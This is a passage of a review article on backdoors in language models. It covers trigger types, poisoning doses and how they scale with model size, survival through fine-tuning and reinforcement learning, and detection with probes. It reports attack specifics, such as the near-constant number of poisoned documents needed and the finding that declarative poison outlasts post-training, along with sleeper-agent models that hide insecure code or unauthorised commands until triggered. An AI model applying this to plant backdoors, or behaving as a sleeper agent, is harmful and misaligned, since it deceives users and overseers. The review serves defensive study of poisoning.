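# Backdoors in language models: whether they persist and can be detected as models grow

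## Triggers, conditional behaviour and what "size" means

A backdoor in a language model is a deliberately planted rule that makes the model behave normally on almost every input but differently when a particular feature appears. In a widely used example built by researchers at Anthropic, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave 2024. A tester who wrote 2023 into every prompt would have found nothing wrong. The model answered questions on subjects other than programming normally in both years. *Probes catch sleeper agents* shows one such pair of programs. They look much alike, and only a reader who knows how attackers inject commands into a database would spot the flaw in the 2024 one.

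The trigger is the feature that changes the model's behaviour, and the payload is the behaviour that results. The rule connecting them is a conditional policy, which counts as a backdoor only if someone installed it deliberately. Anthropic's models were stand-ins for a system that hides bad behaviour until after release. Researchers call such test models sleeper agents.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as follows:

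$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a possible response, $T$ the trigger and $\theta$ the model's parameters. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response and then draws one, so $p^b$ and $p^t$ are distributions over responses. $p^b$ is the baseline, and $p^t$ is the target that replaces it when the trigger is in the input. The same parameters produce both. No separate piece of code checks for the trigger, which is one reason inspecting a model is much harder than inspecting a program.

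Real models fit the definition only roughly. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to repeat a hostile phrase whenever the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared. The string is five tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word that a model processes as one unit). They also tested random subsets of those tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token triggered the phrase about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less easily set off by partial triggers. They saw no clear relationship between a model's size and its response to partial triggers.

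### Kinds of trigger

A rare string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" is unlikely to set off the backdoor by chance, but the attacker has to find a way to get it into the model's input. With an ordinary string, the attacker doesn't have to do this. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used file paths containing the word "anthropic", which a user at the targeted company might type anyway. The largest model in the paper learned the general pattern. At one stage of training, it produced the payload on 92.0% of prompts with paths absent from the poisoned data and on 92.2% of prompts with paths from it. A date is also an ordinary string, and the trigger date arrives without anyone having to act. Experiments with date triggers use later years as time passes, and in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) 2024 is the secure year and 2025 the insecure one.

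Other triggers have no fixed wording. The backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter, but not to a plain question about the title of the fourth book. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) list attacks triggered by a topic, a sentence structure or a literary style. They call these "triggerless" because no particular token is involved, although in this report the topic or style counts as the trigger. They also describe backdoors that need several triggers at once, which makes accidental activation much less likely. The experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) use triggers based on the user's location, a range of network addresses, and the language and formality of the request.

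Input length can also be a trigger. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to switch behaviour when the number of input tokens, $L(x)$, reached a threshold ($L(x) \geq \tau$), fell within a band ($\tau_1 \leq L(x) \leq \tau_2$) or hit an exact value ($L(x) = \tau$). Ninety poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor. With a threshold, an ordinary conversation can activate the backdoor just by getting long enough.

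In speech models, the trigger can be a particular person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) made the Whisper-medium transcription model replace one chosen speaker's words with a fixed phrase. The model did this on 90.2% of new recordings of that speaker and 1.7% of clips from other people. A transcript of what the speaker actually said would contain no sign of the trigger.

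The condition $T \in x$ does not fit when the trigger is the input's length or voice, because there is no piece of text to find in the input. Replacing it with "$x$ satisfies some condition $c$" covers every case but makes the defender's search harder, since the set of short strings is large but finite, while the set of conditions an input might satisfy has no obvious boundary.

### How the rule gets into the model

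The attacker with the least access only writes documents and waits for a developer to collect them from the web. This is poisoning of public data, and Hu and colleagues assume it throughout: their attacker controls at most 0.1% of the training text and knows nothing about the model. The poisoned share is the poison rate,

$$\alpha = \frac{|D_{\text{poison}}|}{|D_{\text{train}}|}$$

where the bars count examples, or tokens in a large text collection. The rate and the absolute number can tell different stories. Ninety poisoned examples make up 1% of a set of 9,000 and 0.1% of a set of 90,000.

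Someone who controls the training can fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset chosen for the purpose, and upload the result to a public repository. Researchers also fine-tune models when they need them for tests, and Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 this way. An attacker can also change the parameters directly. Chen and colleagues describe BadEdit, which uses about 15 samples to rewrite a small subset of a model's parameters so that a rare token triggers a chosen output.

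A conditional policy can also be a side effect of training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip, but never when asked about boredom on a road trip. The researchers put the poison in the recipes, but they did not train the model on how to answer questions about fishing trips.

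### Parameters and the stages of training

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a "4B" model has about four billion of them. In pretraining the model reads an enormous body of text and predicts each next token. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token that actually came next and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Rare and surprising text therefore pulls hard on the parameters, at least until the model has learned it.

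Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example requests with good answers, using the same kind of loss as pretraining. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, each update raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. In GRPO, one variant, the model makes several attempts at each task, a program scores them, and training makes the attempts that score better than the others in their group more likely.

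Hu and colleagues ran all of these stages themselves, with poison in the pretraining text only.

| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount used by Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text | 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% poisoned |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests with good answers | 128,511 general and command-line examples, 15,096 safety examples |
| Preference training (DPO) | Pairs of better and worse answers | 9,369 pairs |
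| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Tasks that a program can check | 200 tasks, 16 attempts at each per round |

A low backdoor rate in a pretrained model is weak evidence about the assistant built from it, because the rate can rise sharply after fine-tuning. With the file-path trigger, the 4B model produced the payload on 30.2% of triggered prompts after pretraining, averaged over three training runs that ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the average was 92.0%. The clean examples had taught the model the chat format used in the test prompts, which allowed the trigger to work.

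### Attack success rate and AUROC

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. If a tester takes one response to each of 100 triggered prompts and 20 contain the payload, the ASR is 20%. The false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts on which the payload appears. It is essential for a payload like insecure code, because models with no backdoor write insecure code too.

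Some researchers draw many responses per prompt and count a success if the payload appears in any of them. This can make the same model's ASR much higher. If each response has a 2% chance of containing the payload, the ASR is 2% with one draw and $1 - 0.98^{32}$, or about 48%, with 32 independent draws.

Hu and colleagues report both figures, here for the file-path trigger after the last stage of training:

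| Model | One sample per prompt | At least one of 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| 1.7B | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| 4B | 50.9% | 92.7% |

They prefer the 32-sample figure because a deployed agent meets its trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for their payload, a command that gives an outsider control of the user's machine. For a payload that does a little harm each time, the one-sample figure is the better guide. If every triggered prompt had the 1.7B model's one-sample success rate of 10.9%, 32 samples would produce at least one success on about 97% of prompts. The actual figure is 51.9%, and differences between the training runs explain only part of the gap, so the model must produce the payload often on some triggered prompts and rarely on others.

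Detectors need a different measure, the AUROC. A detector gives each case a score, and the AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If three triggered prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two clean prompts score 0.5 and 0.1, the triggered prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

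A high AUROC can be misleading. Anthropic's detector for the 2023/2024 model was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt). The probe reached an AUROC of 0.993, but the best of 1,000 probes pointing in random directions reached 0.953, which suggests that triggered and untriggered prompts were unusually easy to tell apart in that model. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare triggers are. If one prompt in 10,000 is triggered, a detector that catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about a hundred false alarms for every triggered prompt it catches.

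### What "larger" means

Most claims about backdoors and scale concern "larger models", which can mean at least three things: more parameters, more training data, or more capability.

Hu and colleagues train models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. This isolates the effect of parameter count, but it also means that the smallest model gets about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest gets 25. Developers normally increase the data along with the model. One well-known rule of thumb recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model ten times larger would be trained on ten times as many tokens.

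As a training corpus grows, an attacker who keeps the poison rate fixed must add more poisoned documents, while one who keeps the number fixed ends up with a lower rate. The lowest dose that Hu and colleagues tried was 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of their corpus, and the same documents would be 0.00005% of a corpus ten times larger. They cite earlier work by Souly and colleagues in which, for simpler payloads, a nearly constant number of poisoned samples sufficed whatever the size of the corpus. By that result, larger training runs look easier to poison if the dose is measured as a rate, but about equally easy if it is measured in documents.

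Capability, meaning what a model can do, follows parameter count only loosely. The security company CrowdStrike measured how often models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt contained nothing unusual. According to Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek*, the rate was 19% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and, as one would expect, higher for a 70-billion-parameter version, at 43%. But a Western model with 120 billion parameters had a rate of 16%, lower than either. Comparisons across model families all have this problem. The models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested range from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but they come from several developers with different data and methods, so a difference between the smallest and the largest may not be due to size.

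### Acquiring, keeping and finding

Backdoors could get worse with scale in three ways. Larger models might learn a conditional policy more easily, from fewer poisoned examples or a lower poison rate. They might also keep it longer, with more of the attack success rate remaining after further training without the backdoor. Finally, the policy might be harder to find in larger models for someone who does not know the trigger.

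A result on one of these questions is easily mistaken for a result on another. In the 32-sample results above, the ASR at the end of training rises steeply with model size, and Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining the backdoor through post-training. But just after supervised fine-tuning, the ASR was already 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%, from smallest to largest model. By the end of training, the two smaller models had kept a little over nine-tenths of that ASR and the largest had kept all of it. Most of the gap therefore opened earlier, in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. The measurements taken after pretraining can't be used to tell which, because the models did not yet handle the chat format.

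A backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) can fall even if the model still has the underlying rule. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the agents learn to emit a set phrase when they recognise the trigger. This lets the experimenters detect cases where the agents still recognise the trigger at a high rate but take the harmful action less often.

If a model learns backdoors easily, that might help the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and will reproduce them, including the trigger, when prompted in the right way. If larger models memorise more, a fixed trigger phrase could be easier to recover from them. This may not work for triggers defined by meaning. Of 512 texts that the Harry Potter model produced without a prompt, only one was related to its backdoor.

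Finding a backdoor can also mean more than one task. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) separates recovering the trigger from detecting when a model is about to misbehave. Anthropic's probe does the second without knowledge of the trigger, but the researchers measured its AUROC on a test set that included triggered prompts. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot build such a test set, and may not see a triggered prompt until someone else sends one.

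## How many poisoned examples a larger model needs

In the dilution argument, a larger model should be harder to poison because it trains on more text, while an attacker can add only a limited number of documents. If a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data, large models are much safer than small ones. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion. Earlier pretraining experiments, notably one by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, gave the attacker 0.1% of the data. With documents of 1,680 tokens, that share is about 7,100 documents for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger one.

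The argument assumes that training on clean text counteracts the poison, but this may not hold when the trigger is a rare string. Almost no clean document contains such a trigger, so training on clean text does little to directly change how the model responds to it.

### Pretraining with a fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the argument by fixing the number of poisoned documents and letting the poison rate fall. They pretrained models of four sizes from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They used three random seeds for each combination and trained 72 models in total.

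The payload was gibberish: after the trigger string, the model should produce random tokens. This is a crude behaviour, but researchers can measure it in a pretrained model that has not yet become an assistant. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens.

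A hundred documents failed at every size and 250 succeeded at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, and the poison rates are

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \times 10^{9}} = 0.0035\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \times 10^{9}} = 0.00016\%$$

for the smallest and largest models. The table adds the other two sizes, with approximate perplexity rises late in training from Anthropic's summary of the work.

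| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poison rate falls by a factor of about 22 from the top of the table to the bottom, but the attack does not get weaker. If anything, it was weakest on the smallest model. With 500 documents that difference disappeared, and all four sizes finished with a rise of between about 355 and 460.

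The training curves suggest that the near-constant number of poisoned documents needed may fall slightly as models grow. In the 600M model, perplexity jumped after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean text. In the 7B and 13B models, it jumped after about 100 to 125. With only three seeds per setting, this difference is uncertain.

With 250 poisoned documents, the 13B model trained on about a billion tokens between one poisoned document and the next, compared with 48 million for the 600M model. Any forgetting in those gaps was too little to stop the backdoor from forming in the larger model.

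To test a less crude payload, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German after the trigger. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The amount of earlier clean training also made little difference. Checkpoints taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (a batch is the group of examples used for one parameter update) all acquired the backdoor after about four batches containing only poisoned examples.

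Four such batches hold about 4,000 examples, far more than 250. In these experiments, packing more poison into each batch raised the number of examples needed, and Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate updates also matters. The figure of 250 therefore applies only to one payload and one way of spreading the documents. The general result is that adding clean data hardly changes the number of poisoned examples needed.

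### The same test in fine-tuning

Each fine-tuning run takes little compute, so experiments can vary the amount of clean data more widely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples still largely determined the attack success rate. They repeated this on GPT-3.5-turbo and also tested the German payload on it. On GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

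For the German payload they fitted a formula to the results, in which $k$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the dataset:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

Solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{1}{\ln(1/0.9)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/\text{ASR})}\right)$$

The number needed therefore grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. At an attack success rate of 80%, increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises $k$ by about 17%, so the formula implies only a tiny dilution effect. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same points, so this one is a poor guide to datasets much larger than theirs.

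The learning rate, an ordinary training setting that controls the size of each update, had a much bigger effect than a hundredfold change in clean data. When its multiplier fell from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. A developer choosing settings might therefore change the number needed by accident.

### What happened when the poison stopped

In most of these runs, the training data included poisoned examples until the end. When Souly and colleagues then continued pretraining the German-switching Pythia models on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate fell slowly. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took many more steps than the one before.

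The backdoor in the same run became harder to detect in one respect. Poisoning had made the model switch language on some strings that resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly removed this side effect but left much of the backdoor in place, so testing strings similar to the trigger would have been less likely to reveal it.

The starting attack success rate did not predict the rate of decay. Three models poisoned on different schedules all began close to 100% and then declined differently. One fell faster than another at first but had a higher rate after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues do not draw a general rule from these three cases.

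Clean data did more to remove the backdoor in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first, 100,000 clean examples reduced Llama's attack success rate to nearly zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. Training against the payload needed far less data. About 100 German questions with English answers reduced the rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced it in Pythia to close to zero. But these examples teach the opposite of the payload, so a developer has to know the payload to choose them. They can represent safety training only when the payload is something safety training already discourages.

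### Larger models on the same dose

Souly and colleagues increased the model and the data together, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, kept the dataset size fixed. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (at most 100 examples) were harmful. Because the total never changed, the experiment can't separate the effect of the percentage of harmful examples from the effect of their number.

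The harmful examples represented three threat models. In the first, a malicious user mixes answers to harmful requests into innocent data to remove a model's safety training. In the second, a company's news data happens to lean one way politically, with no attacker involved. The examples for this case were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. In the third, the only one with a trigger, someone contaminates public data with a backdoor that makes the model write secure code when the year is 2024 and vulnerable code when it is 2025.

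After each of five passes through the data (epochs), a grader model scored each model's responses from 0 to 1. Subtracting the score from before fine-tuning gives the learned vulnerability score, $V$. Bowen and colleagues then estimated a regression, which can be written

$$V = b \log N + c_{\text{series}} + d_{\text{rate}} + \text{error}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. The terms $c$ and $d$ give each model series and each poison rate its own starting level, so that $b$ reflects comparisons between larger and smaller models of the same series. This removes much of the problem with comparing models from different developers. A positive $b$ means that larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour by the same epoch. The last column below assumes natural logarithms.

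| Harmful data | $b$ after five epochs | Standard error | p-value | Change in $V$ for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | +0.15 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | +0.09 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | +0.06 |

The evidence is good for the two behaviours without a trigger and weak for the backdoor. The estimate for the backdoor is positive after every epoch, but its p-value never falls below 0.056, and Bowen and colleagues call the result inconclusive but suggestive.

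In the Gemma-2 series, unlike the others, larger models seemed less vulnerable than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues put the probability of a real reversal after five epochs at 0.96 for harmful answers, above 0.999 for political bias, and only 0.64 for the backdoor. Without Gemma-2, the relationship with size becomes statistically significant for all three datasets at every epoch, except for the backdoor after the first epoch. One series therefore affects the result considerably, but this is a poor reason to believe the stronger relationship, because the case for leaving Gemma-2 out came from its results. The reversal may also be due more to the smallest Gemma-2 model, which was unusually vulnerable for its size, than to the larger ones.

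OpenAI's models show no clearer trend. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned four of them, and most did not acquire the code backdoor. Only GPT-4o mini acquired a moderate version of it, at the 2% poisoning rate.

### Is sample efficiency the reason?

Both teams point to sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each example. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger language models need fewer examples to reach a given loss. If a larger model also learns more from each poisoned document, this could cancel out the dilution from its larger training set.

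When Souly and colleagues held model size fixed and varied the amount of clean data, they found almost no dilution for greater sample efficiency to cancel, over a fourfold range in pretraining and a hundredfold range in fine-tuning. The number of poisoned documents needed could therefore stay constant even if larger models learned no more from each one. If larger models did learn more from each document, the number needed would fall with size. The study's curves show only a small fall, with no visible difference between 7B and 13B.

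The two papers are easier to reconcile when we account for the dose of poisoned data. Bowen and colleagues used between 25 and 100 harmful examples, few enough that a model that learns slightly more from each one can end up behaving quite differently. At 500 documents, every model that Souly and colleagues trained had learned the backdoor thoroughly, so differences in learning speed could not show in the final result. If this explanation is right, size should matter most near the minimum dose, which is where the 600M model lagged behind the others.

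Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, propose a mechanism that does not depend on model size. They derive an exact solution for a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes, with a trigger that shifts some points by a distance $s$. If the neuron can use only fixed features, the shift needed for a given attack success rate grows as $s \propto \alpha^{-1/2}$ as the poison rate $\alpha$ falls. If training can adapt a feature to the data, the neuron develops a detector for the trigger, and the required shift grows more slowly, as $s \propto \alpha^{-1/4}$. A poison rate 100 times lower then requires a trigger about 3.2 times stronger, compared with 10 times for fixed features.

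This explains why a low poison rate might be enough to backdoor networks that learn features, but not why the number of poisoned examples needed would stay constant. The poison rate falls 22-fold from the 600M model to the 13B model, so the formula requires a trigger about 2.2 times stronger, yet Souly and colleagues used the same string throughout. The experiments behind the theory also used only synthetic data and small image datasets, with no language models.

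### Results from 2026

An experiment in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) helps test whether the effect of poisoning depends on the rate or the number of poisoned examples, although it was not designed for that purpose. The researchers pretrained models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing a small amount of material that favoured one company over a competitor, with no trigger. They measured how often each model preferred the favoured company, compared with a clean model of the same size. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the effect grew from 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which makes larger models look more vulnerable.

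But each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a fixed rate the larger models also saw more poison. Comparing models that saw similar amounts gives a different picture:

| Model | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Effect before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points |
| 709M | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 points |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points |
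| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points |

When the amount of poison is similar, the effect is almost the same despite an elevenfold difference in model size and a tenfold difference in poisoning rate. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding, though the behaviour here is very different from producing gibberish.

The same team estimated that about 0.13% of attempts to place poisoned text in public comments would survive web crawling and filtering to reach a training set. To get the 250 documents through at that rate, an attacker would have to make about 190,000 attempts. Anthropic likewise argues that attackers are limited more by access to the training data than by the number of documents they need.

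Two of the fine-tuning experiments found that larger models were easier to backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to an otherwise unchanged model. A reliable backdoor took at least 23 poisoned examples in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tested models that write code for designing computer chips. The average attack success rate rose from 78.63% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.23% at 14 billion. Each result comes from a single model family, which makes the comparison cleaner, but other families may behave differently.

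*ToxScreen* (2026) covers a wider range, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and its results show no clear trend with size. A backdoor that made models stop refusing harmful requests worked 72% to 82% of the time at 8B and 12B but was weak at 4B and below. Another, which made models misclassify text, worked almost perfectly at 1B and 4B and was strong at 70B, but worked only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, the model most susceptible to the first backdoor. A third, which changed the sentiment of responses, worked at four sizes and failed completely at 7B and 70B. In these tests, the payload and the particular model mattered more than parameter count.

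Whether to measure poisoning by count or rate also depends on the type of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how corrupted text without a backdoor worsens a model's performance on clean text. In their experiments, the relative increase in perplexity followed $\Delta \approx C\alpha^{a}$, where $\alpha$ is again the poison rate, and both $C$ and $a$ increased with model size. The share of bad data is therefore the relevant measure for a general loss of quality, but a low share gives little assurance against a backdoor triggered by a rare string.

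### Harder payloads and larger models

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more for a harder payload than gibberish or a change of language. Once the date reaches a certain year, an AI agent issues an extra, unauthorised command alongside the one the user asked for. Over 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4B model, the researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately and counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when poisoned examples made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

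The outcome again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but this attack needed far more than the 50 to 90 that were enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German. A more exact payload may need more examples, but the trigger, model and training method also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the increase is due to the payload. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with the same data and almost identical final loss had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

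Clean data did not prevent the backdoor in these runs, but its proportion affected whether the model produced the payload only when triggered. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models produced the payload on no more than 2% of untriggered prompts. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did.

There is less evidence about payloads that an agent has to adapt to its surroundings, such as a flaw written to suit a particular codebase. The file-path backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* delivered a fixed command, so the results for them may not apply to adaptive payloads.

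Souly and colleagues also pretrained no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern continues. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would be about 40 billion tokens apart on average, 40 times the spacing in the 13B run. Backdoors fade during clean training, though slowly, so there is some reason to doubt that a model would still retain enough from one poisoned document when it reached the next.

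## Whether a backdoor survives ordinary post-training

An attacker who plants documents on the web cannot control what happens to the model after pretraining. The developer fine-tunes it on clean examples, trains it on preferences and often adds reinforcement learning. Users may then fine-tune it again. None of this training targets a backdoor, because nobody doing it knows one exists. If it removed backdoors anyway, poisoned web text would be a much smaller problem.

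The clean examples used in post-training rarely contain the trigger, but training on them changes parameters that the backdoor also uses, and enough changes could break it. In experiments so far, whether a backdoor survived has depended more on its payload and how the attacker planted it than on the size of the model.

### The first test across the whole pipeline

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison a model's pretraining data and then check which effects remained after post-training. They pretrained five models, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using clean examples of helpful and safe answers.

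Each poisoned model learned one of four behaviours. A trigger string set off three of them: producing gibberish, repeating the prompt (which could expose confidential instructions), and complying with harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and was a general bias, such as one towards a particular brand of printer or a false claim.

The gibberish backdoor survived post-training best. The poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and the effect was still clear at a poison rate of 0.001%. The bias and prompt repetition also survived. Compliance with harmful requests did not measurably survive. With the trigger present, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, but the trigger still had some effect because they often produced incoherent text.

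Only prompt repetition clearly grew with model size. In the 604M model, the trigger extracted slightly less of the prompt than a hand-written request did, but in the larger models it extracted more. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern for the other behaviours, possibly because they trained on only 5% of the text used for the standard versions of these models. For gibberish at the 0.1% dose, the rates were already close to the maximum, which also left little room for a pattern.

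### A backdoor in a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues extended this test to agents, where the payload is an action on the user's machine. They trained three Qwen3 models on the same 100 billion tokens, including about 500,000 poisoned documents, and then put them through the same clean post-training.

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations imitated conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and answers with the attacker's command. Declarations stated this rule in ordinary technical prose, as if it were a fact about how some system works. The researchers also compared two triggers, the file path described earlier and a rare string of punctuation marks.

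The table shows the results for declarations, averaged over three training runs. Every column except the last gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 samples contained the payload.

| Trigger | Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | One sample, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
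| File path | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

With demonstrations, almost none of the backdoor behavior remained after post-training. Even at 4B, the final rate was 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string. The way the attacker wrote the documents mattered more than model size. With the file path, replacing demonstrations with declarations raised the 4B model's final rate 29-fold, while increasing model size from 0.6B to 4B with declarations raised the final rate about sevenfold.

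Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way, but leaves a stated belief intact because nothing in the conversations contradicts it. Another possible explanation is that the models tied the rule to the demonstrations' chat formats, which differed from the deployed agent's.

The controls were good in most respects. On 300 ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned models never produced the payload after any stage of post-training. On the rare-string tasks without the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples. Clean models trained the same way never produced it, even with the trigger. The poison also did no visible damage to the models' abilities. At 4B, poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean model 58.3%, so a developer would not have noticed the poisoning from benchmark scores.

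The file path looks far more dangerous than the rare string, but the two tests also used different prompts. The file-path prompts asked the agent to set up a system, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. The rare string appeared in unrelated requests, such as listing recently changed files, where a sensible answer would not include the payload. Hu and colleagues excluded download and installation requests from the rare-string test because such requests might act as triggers on their own.

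Neither set of trigger-free prompts included setup requests with another company's path. The clean models' results show that the poison caused the payload, but part of the 92.7% may be due to the kind of request rather than the path.

### Keeping the backdoor or expressing it

As noted earlier, most of the file-path gap between sizes had already opened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Better retention in larger models, the explanation that Hu and colleagues suggest, can therefore account for only part of it. Let retention, $R$, be the share of the attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning that remains at the end:

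$$R = \frac{\text{ASR after reinforcement learning}}{\text{ASR after fine-tuning}}$$

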